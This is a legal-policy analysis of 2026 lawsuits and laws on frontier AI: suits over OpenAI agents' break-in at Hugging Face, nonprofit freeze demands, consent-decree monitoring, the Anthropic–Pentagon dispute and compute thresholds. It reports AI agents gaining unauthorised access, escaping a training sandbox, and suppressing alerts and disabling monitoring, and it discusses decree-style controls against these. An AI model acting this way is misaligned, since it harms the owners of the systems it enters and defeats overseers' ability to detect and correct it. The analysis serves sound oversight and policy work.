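The attorney general can bring both claims without being a victim. Anyone else needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute that the law recognises. Hugging Face plainly had such a stake but indicated that it would not sue. Tyler Whitmer, who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

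LASST, a legal nonprofit, filed its suit on 29 September. It wants an order that bars OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and makes the company change its development practices. As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has ever hacked it.

It therefore also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Until 2004, anyone could sue under that law on behalf of the public, but California's voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the unfair practice. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that LASST claims to have lost staff time and money by diverting them to educating regulators, other groups and the public about the attack.

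This has some support in California precedent. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had used staff time to help members deal with an insurer's policy. The state's Supreme Court accepted that as a loss, provided that the work served the group's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST clearly had the mission. But when a legal nonprofit explains "legal issues" to regulators, that may look a lot like its ordinary work, or like preparation for a lawsuit, so whether the case survives could depend on LASST's time sheets.

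LASST would probably fail in federal court. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, that a group cannot create standing by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, which is a good reason to sue in San Francisco Superior Court.

Even if LASST has standing, it has to show that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. Since January 2026, another state law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes both provisions. The newer law stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not prove that anybody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. It also covers AI "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff",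 and OpenAI can point out that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI's spokesman calls the suit "completely without merit".

The other nonprofit suit goes much further. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. They argue that carrying on would create a public nuisance, endanger computer systems and violate California's policy of promoting safe AI.

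According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, these groups also say they diverted resources from other planned work to address the harms each company's models threaten to cause. That may be enough under the Aetna ruling, but the groups must link the spending to all five companies, and the best-documented incidents involve OpenAI.

### Proving harm that has not happened

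Courts also want a dispute to be ripe, meaning the facts are developed enough for a judge to reach a definite decision. California and LASST can point to an attack that took place. The four nonprofits cite past incidents, but they want an order about models that do not exist yet, whose abilities and safeguards nobody can examine. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urge caution about such suits.

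The plaintiffs' best evidence is the defendants' own statements, which a court can generally admit against them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can control them. But these are opinions about a technology over many years, and a judge would still have to connect them to a particular model and harm.

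One in four is also well short of "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil cases. Some judges have thought that standard too strict when the possible harm is very serious. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical-waste site in the village of Wilsonville and remove the waste, although no contamination had yet spread. The majority found future harm highly probable. A concurring judge argued that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe. The four nonprofits need a court to accept something like his view. But experts could study the soil and the old mine beneath the Wilsonville site, and nobody has comparable evidence about a model that hasn't been trained yet.

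California and LASST only need to show that an incident like July's could happen again. OpenAI can answer that it has strengthened its safeguards and paused training of its most capable models. But a voluntary pause doesn't normally defeat a request for an injunction if the company is free to resume, and OpenAI has said it will resume once it is confident in its safeguards. Its later disclosures don't help its case either. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that an agent got out of a training sandbox in September and reached a public chatbot. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

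Even if a plaintiff proves danger, a judge may decide that a freeze is a matter for legislators. A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it was safe. In 2025, OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, he writes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Under a similar doctrine, California courts can refuse an injunction that would require them to make complex economic policy. A court would have much more reason to apply that doctrine to a freeze on five companies than to an order to secure a sandbox.

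Florida has tried to avoid the problem by asking the court to leave the technical judgement to third parties. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. On 28 September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing any model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval" while the case runs, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. Tom's Hardware points out that Florida's consumer law provides for injunctions that are effective "throughout the state". OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so an injunction might not reach its work there. Bonta, as California's attorney general, would not face that difficulty.

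### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI on safety. He and Delaware's attorney general could have opposed the company's restructuring in October 2025, and they secured 20 concessions for letting it proceed. Not For Private Gain sets out the main ones:

- On safety and security, directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission (that AGI should benefit all of humanity) and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
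- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources that it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least two directors must sit on the nonprofit's board alone.
- The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

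The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had resisted. But as of September 2026, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures.

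The two attorneys general can enforce these promises. California's can do so because he supervises charitable assets, even those of a nonprofit incorporated in another state, according to a petition from the San Francisco Foundation. Members of the public generally cannot sue over a charity's broken promises unless the attorney general lets them act in his name. Otherwise, they can only press him to act, as a coalition did when it urged Attorney General Bonta, in a press release from the Economic Security Project, to revisit the agreement.

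Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the agreement. Bonta's November claims rest on general law, although the agreement seems the more obvious basis for a claim. One likely reason is that its central promise governs what directors consider when making decisions. To prove a breach, he would need evidence that they weighed profit when deciding how to test a model, and they may never have discussed that test. The number of directors is far easier to check, but a second independent director would not have secured the sandbox.

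OpenAI's own safety rules give him limited help. In its Preparedness Framework, the company promises to stop further development when a model reaches "critical" capabilities, until adequate safeguards exist. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain finds that this second framework omits the promise and mostly covers publicly released models. SB 53 attaches penalties to the weaker framework, and it did not clearly cover an attack that injured nobody.

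### How a judge supervises an order

An order to work more safely may last for years, and it has to be specific enough for the judge to tell whether OpenAI has disobeyed it. The requests so far differ a good deal in how specific they are.

| Who is asking | What the order would require | What the judge would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| California | Monitoring systems and secure test environments | Whether OpenAI has installed them and whether they work |
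| LASST | No access to other people's systems without permission | Whether an agent got in |
| Four nonprofits | No system more capable than each company's current best | Which of two models is more capable |
| Florida | No new model without outside approval | Whether the approver agreed, and whether it was competent and independent |
| Eight other states | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values | What counts as self-improving, and whose values |

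Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes the request that the eight states filed in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. A judge could hardly enforce that request as worded. LASST's request is the clearest, but a breach would be discovered only after another break-in.

Many cases like California's end in a consent decree, a settlement that the judge turns into a court order. The company usually admits nothing but accepts specific duties for a fixed period. Consent decrees suit technical subjects because the two sides' engineers can write the details. The decree often requires a monitor, an outsider whom the company pays to inspect its work and report to the court. A judge can also appoint a special master (California's courts call the equivalent a referee) to hear evidence on technical disputes and recommend how to resolve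 them.

If the company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt. In California, ordinary contempt carries a fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail for each act. A deliberate breach of an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, or per day if it continues. At $6,000 a day, a year of defiance would cost about $2.2 million. A frontier developer could afford that, so the pressure to obey would come mainly from the judge's power to jail people until they comply and to impose stricter terms.

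The case of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, shows that even extensive court supervision can fall short. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline-safety rules and obstructing the investigation, and in January 2017 a federal judge put it on probation for five years under an outside monitor. Because this was a criminal sentence, the court had more leverage than Bonta would get from a civil injunction.

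During the probation, PG&E's power lines started a series of wildfires, including the one that destroyed the town of Paradise in 2018. Judge William Alsup, who had taken over the case, proposed that the company reinspect its entire grid and remove every tree that could fall on a line. PG&E put the cost at $75 billion to $150 billion. In April 2019, Alsup instead imposed narrower conditions that required PG&E to obey the state's tree-clearance laws, carry out its own wildfire plan, and pay no dividends until it complied. The monitor's team made unannounced inspections and found dangerous trees that the company's contractors had missed.

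When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires in those five years and killed 113 people. He called it a "continuing menace to California". Most of the deaths came before he imposed the wildfire terms, so the figures don't show that those terms failed. But fatal fires continued under them, and he could not legally extend the probation. The monitor could count the trees PG&E had missed, but the grid was too large and neglected to be made safe in the time available.

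### Supervision inside an AI laboratory

A decree based on what went wrong in July could be fairly concrete. It might require OpenAI to:

- have outside specialists try to break out of a sandbox before it runs hacking tests there
- run its monitoring software on every such test
- keep network logs where neither the agents nor the team running the test can alter them
- stop a test as soon as agents in separate sandboxes communicate
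- tell the monitor about any escape within a day

A monitor could verify all of this without deciding how dangerous a model is. The third item has mattered more since October's disclosure, because a monitor who relies on OpenAI's own alerts would see nothing if the agents had switched those alerts off.

The monitor would have to act much faster than in PG&E's case. Trees grow slowly enough for an inspector to visit every few months, but the agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. The monitor would need people inside the company who had live access to the logs and could pause a test before any dispute about it was settled. They would also need software to help them read the records, since the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If that software were another AI model, the court would want to know who had tested it.

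Developers will object that such access exposes their secrets, but the Microsoft antitrust case suggests that a court can manage that risk. Under a 2002 decree, three software experts formed a technical committee with access to Microsoft's source code, at the company's expense and under a duty of confidentiality. The case also shows how long technical compliance can take. The decree was due to last five years but ran until 2011, largely because Microsoft struggled to document its software well enough for competitors to use.

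An order could also be too strict. Before releasing a model, developers run hacking tests to learn what it can do. The fifteen attorneys general in effect asked OpenAI to suspend these tests. If a court banned them, the company would be less likely to break into anyone's servers during a test, but more likely to release a model without knowing what it could do. An order that sets conditions for testing avoids this problem, unless the conditions are so burdensome that the company tests less.

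The conditions would also go out of date. A judge can modify an injunction when the facts change, but the parties have to file motions and wait, perhaps while OpenAI trains its next model. A decree could let the monitor approve a substitute safeguard at once, with the judge hearing objections later. OpenAI would then need the monitor's agreement on technical questions that its own engineers now decide, and both sides would fight hard over who was appointed.

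## Can a court settle a dispute over safety limits between a developer and its government?

California sued OpenAI to make it more careful, whereas the federal government wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government shut it out of defence work. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in response on 9 March 2026. It won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington in September, and military contractors still may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

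### The two limits and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute arose, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts. The limits caused no trouble for two years. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

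The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. His case for the surveillance restriction was mostly about gaps in the law, which he said was not written to address what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits and a supplier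 should not add its own.

On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or get Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is indispensable.

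Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, he signed formal designations under two statutes.

### Two statutes, two courts

Both statutes let officials keep a risky supplier out of government technology. Section 3252 dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. Just Security describes it as a tailored power to override normal contracting rules to protect the most sensitive systems. Section 4713 dates from 2018, and the head of any executive agency can use it.

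Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic had to challenge the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in an ordinary trial court, and it chose one in San Francisco.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
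| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |

### The California rulings

On 26 March, Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the position before 27 February. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

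Her final ruling came on 27 August. By then the government had filed its evidence, and its entire reasoning was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff testified in writing that it could do neither. Once Claude is on a military system, the company cannot access or alter it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before installing it.

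The government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed from other developers only in having lost the Pentagon's trust, largely because it had aired the dispute in public.

Lin held that this did not make the company a supply chain risk under section 3252. Congress was worried about hidden sabotage by hostile suppliers, whereas Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The Secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth declared that there were none, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had looked for one. The risk assessment also came from the wrong official, since the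 Pentagon's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because nobody had called the company a risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if the government suspected the company of sabotage.

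Anthropic also won on due process. The Constitution normally entitles a company to hear the case against it before the government takes away its right to compete for federal work, but Anthropic first saw Michael's reasoning during the lawsuit. Lin thought an earlier chance to reply mattered because the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude works.

The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it. Anthropic lost one substantial claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Lin made the injunction permanent and refused to delay it by a week.

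### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case ran. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. A court deciding such a request weighs the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The judges expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but they described it as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", in a passage quoted by MeriTalk. They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during the war with Iran.

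On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation and Henderson dissented. A law firm's analysis in the National Law Review sets out both opinions. The majority started with the ordinary meaning of "manipulate". It reasoned that a supplier manipulates the design and operation of its product when it trains the product not to perform certain tasks, as Anthropic had done with Claude.

Anthropic argued that Congress was targeting enemies, because the definition that contains "manipulate" also mentions sabotage and malicious functions, and that it had acted in good faith. Katsas answered that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition, once for what someone does to a product and once for the effect on how it works, and that the word doesn't always imply a bad motive. The test was therefore what a supplier does to the product, regardless of its reasons. He accepted that Lin had reasonably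 found no bad motive on Anthropic's part. Section 3252 required a bad motive, because it refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, but section 4713 did not.

Henderson relied on an old rule for reading lists, under which a general phrase at the end covers only things like those before it. Under this rule, a park's ban on "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" would not cover prams. She therefore read "or otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", as covering only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She argued that a broader reading would leave the statute's references to hostile conduct with no effect. She also warned that officials could now designate any contractor for enforcing lawful terms the officials disliked. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

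Both readings are defensible. The majority's best point is that Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010 but "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, and judges usually assume that different words mean different things. Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better. According to an article in the National Law Review, the majority's reading means a software company could be a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or because it sends out updates. Frontier developers are even more exposed, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Even a refusal to help design a biological weapon would fit the majority's definition. A separate requirement that officials find a developer's exclusion necessary for national security protects the developer, but courts rarely second-guess that finding.

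The majority's argument is also hard to reconcile with the facts that Lin recorded. She treated the two disputed limits as contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce through software, whereas the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude. Both kinds of limit can exist at once, and Anthropic does train its models to follow its values. But the Pentagon's demand was about the contract, and signing the clause would not have retrained Claude.

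### Where the courts disagreed about the same events

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the difference between the definitions does not explain. Katsas and Rao found no link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion. They reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated such advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits, so the cause must have been his refusal to sign. Lin saw the continued negotiations as evidence that nobody really feared sabotage.

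The two courts reviewed somewhat different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which are hard to read as ordinary purchasing decisions because Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 designation. But Lin also found that the section 3252 designation was retaliation, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, so at least one court is probably wrong on this point.

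The majority and Lin also disagreed about timing. Section 4713 normally requires a recommendation from senior officials and notice to the supplier before an exclusion, but an agency can act first if it finds an "urgent national security interest", as Hegseth did. The majority accepted that the government needed to act quickly and that a chance to object afterwards was enough. Lin saw no urgency, since the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version of Claude and planned to keep using the existing one for up to six months.

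### What deference did in each case

Courts defer to officials on national security for good reasons. Officials see intelligence that judges don't, they have more experience of military risk, and voters can hold the president responsible for mistakes. Courts defer most when officials predict a danger, and less on constitutional rights. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges have also had to interpret most statutes for themselves. Lin quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

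She said that the section 3252 designation would have failed even under "maximum deference". It depended on the claim that Anthropic might commit sabotage, and the government's own conduct suggested that it did not believe this. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model the company was offering for cyber defence.

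In Washington, the government had much less to prove because motive was irrelevant, so it only had to point to restrictions that Anthropic openly defended. Deference mattered more in deciding whether a milder measure than exclusion would have been enough. The Pentagon could have reviewed its systems one by one and kept Claude where the limits made no difference. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of such a review. Lin applied nearly the same requirement under section 3252 but wanted evidence that someone had considered the alternatives. The outcome therefore depended a good deal on how much explanation the judges expected from the Pentagon.

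Deference also affected how the judges saw the damage to Anthropic. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but in September the majority was sceptical, noting that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. Lin had given similar evidence little weight because her injunction had already suspended the measures before her. The section 4713 designation, however, was in force throughout, so the company's growth is fairly good evidence that this designation alone did not cripple it.

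### What the government did after each ruling

The government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order to block it. It complied for more than five months, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos. But the government's lawyers would not agree to end the measures permanently.

Acting attorney general Todd Blanche declared "a resounding victory for military readiness" after the D.C. Circuit's April order, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon kept its ban on Claude in defence contracts, and in June it refused to reconsider the designation, MLex reported.

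After Lin ruled in August, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" under different laws, so her decision did not help Anthropic there (MLex, 2026). This was legally sound, and it shows how little the California ruling constrained the Pentagon. Unlike states that openly defy international courts, the Pentagon could obey Lin and still keep Anthropic out of defence work, because her order did not affect the second designation.

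Since September, contractors have had to treat the ban as settled for now. They receive requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products in their work for the government, but the ban's reach is unclear. A company may not know, for example, whether it covers accounting software that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract. A National Law Review article predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, which would bring back part of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

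On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Appeals courts grant few such requests, but a divided ruling on a rarely used statute is more likely than most to be reheard. If the judges refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

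In California, the two sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment then made the injunction permanent, which made that appeal largely moot. A later National Law Review article reported no further action in the case.

### What neither court decided

Neither court decided whether the two limits were wise, or whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lin recorded Amodei's doubts about Claude as Anthropic's belief, without finding whether he was right. She didn't need to, because the Pentagon can choose a supplier without proving that the product is safe. If an expert had shown that Claude mistook civilians for soldiers once in fifty attempts, the legal arguments in both cases would have been almost the same.

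Lin did settle one technical question, whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already on military systems. She did not need to test anything, because the government had not contested the company's evidence.

The courts also never had to decide whether the government could force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, which Hegseth threatened but did not try. If he had, a judge would have had to decide whether the Defense Production Act allows the government to rewrite a supplier's terms, and perhaps whether it allows the government to make a company retrain a model. Claude's reliability might therefore have mattered more.

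### Who should set the limits?

The government argues first that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. It also argues that if every supplier imposed its own rules on top of the law, commanders would have to learn what each product was allowed to do, possibly during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

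According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would be a poor arrangement during a missile attack. But the military would have needed to call only for uses the contract prohibited, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any wider say in operations. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

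The case for Anthropic is that suppliers routinely set terms and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer also knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and the government will hear fewer warnings if companies expect to suffer for giving them. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief on their own behalf supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

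Elected officials should decide how the military fights, but that principle doesn't justify everything the government did. The Pentagon could have protected it by not buying Claude, without stopping the Treasury from using the model or forbidding contractors from buying it for unrelated work. The Pentagon's argument is stronger for subcontractors, because another company could build Claude into a military system and make that system subject to Anthropic's terms. But Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded suppliers.

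But Anthropic's right to refuse a contract does not entitle it to one on its own terms. Even if it had won both cases outright, the Pentagon could still have insisted on "all lawful uses" and bought from someone else. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A developer can therefore keep such limits in a military contract only while the military wants its model badly enough to accept them. Congress could change that by banning the two uses, which would then no longer be "lawful uses" whichever company's model the Pentagon bought.

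## Can a legal standard keep up with changing capabilities?

Anyone who writes a law about AI capabilities has to decide how precisely to define what it covers. Congress would face this choice if it banned autonomous killing and mass surveillance. It could use broad language like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but then someone would have to decide later what was appropriate. Or it could set a number, such as how many seconds an operator must have to cancel a strike.

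*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, compares two ways to write a law. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts ("no faster than 100 km/h"), while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards ("drive at a reasonable speed"). A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to study the subject and anticipate what will happen. A standard takes more work to apply because drivers have to guess what a judge would call reasonable, and the judge has to work it out in each case. Rules are therefore best for conduct that is common and similar each time, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied.

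Neither a rule nor a standard suits frontier AI well. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their accidents have little in common, which favours a standard. But developers need to know what the law requires before a model escapes, and a rule makes that clearer. However, a rule reflects what lawmakers knew when they wrote it. A court's first ruling on a standard can guide everyone afterwards, almost as a rule would, but in AI that ruling may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

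### Thresholds that count computing power

The most precise rules in AI law are compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets one ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

Compute is a practical legal trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an outsider can estimate the amount from the number of chips and how long they ran. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

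But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a model that once needed *C* operations needs *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. For a model that needed 10²⁶ at the start:

| Years later | Compute needed if efficiency triples each year | Compute needed if it grows sixfold each year |
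|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 1.7×10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 2.8×10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁴ | 4.6×10²³ |

An equally capable model falls below California's threshold with any improvement in efficiency, and below the EU's after about 25 months at the slower rate of improvement or 15 months at the faster one.

Both rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. The range was five to 14 months, so after two years the model in the table might need anywhere from 3.6×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁵ operations. Some later estimates are closer to sixfold a year. These studies also measure general performance, such as how well a model predicts text, and skill at hacking could improve faster or slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in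 AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, so smaller developers may benefit less than the averages suggest.

A threshold can also become too broad. The largest training runs grow every year, so models that are no longer near the frontier pass it too. Epoch AI, a research institute, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ floating-point operations by mid-2025. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models, but it would also miss more of the capable models that efficient training produces with less compute.

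SB 53's threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). It does not count the computing power a model uses after training, although a model can often do more if it works on a task for longer or alongside many copies of itself. A company that has trained a model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to models above the threshold. If a smaller model causes a critical safety incident, the law "encourages" the company to report it but does not require it to.

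California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature then has to pass a new law to change them.

### A safety framework with legal force

California's SB 53 leaves most safety questions to developers. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the risk. If the company breaks its own rules, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

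The company can update its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and it knows its own models better than legislators do. But it also chooses how demanding the framework is. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a weaker framework can take effect before the public learns of it.

The first public dispute over this arrangement came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

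OpenAI replied that it had to provide those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, admits that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy. OpenAI promised to clarify the text later. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, thought the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

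The interpretation mattered because the company would have struggled to defend itself under the watchdog's reading. The company monitored the model's internal use only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

On OpenAI's own reading, a court would have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company said that it had not shown any, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts. But it also admitted that it had no robust test for this ability. The system card contains evidence for both sides:

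- In simulated attacks on computer networks, the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency".
- US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work.
- The security company Irregular gave it a set of attacks with many stages, and it solved none of them.

OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each ability. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that rating out, but it left out the extra safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had also needed to rule out long-range autonomy, it would probably have had to add the safeguards. A developer can have good reasons for setting different burdens of proof for different risks, but its framework should say so before the release.

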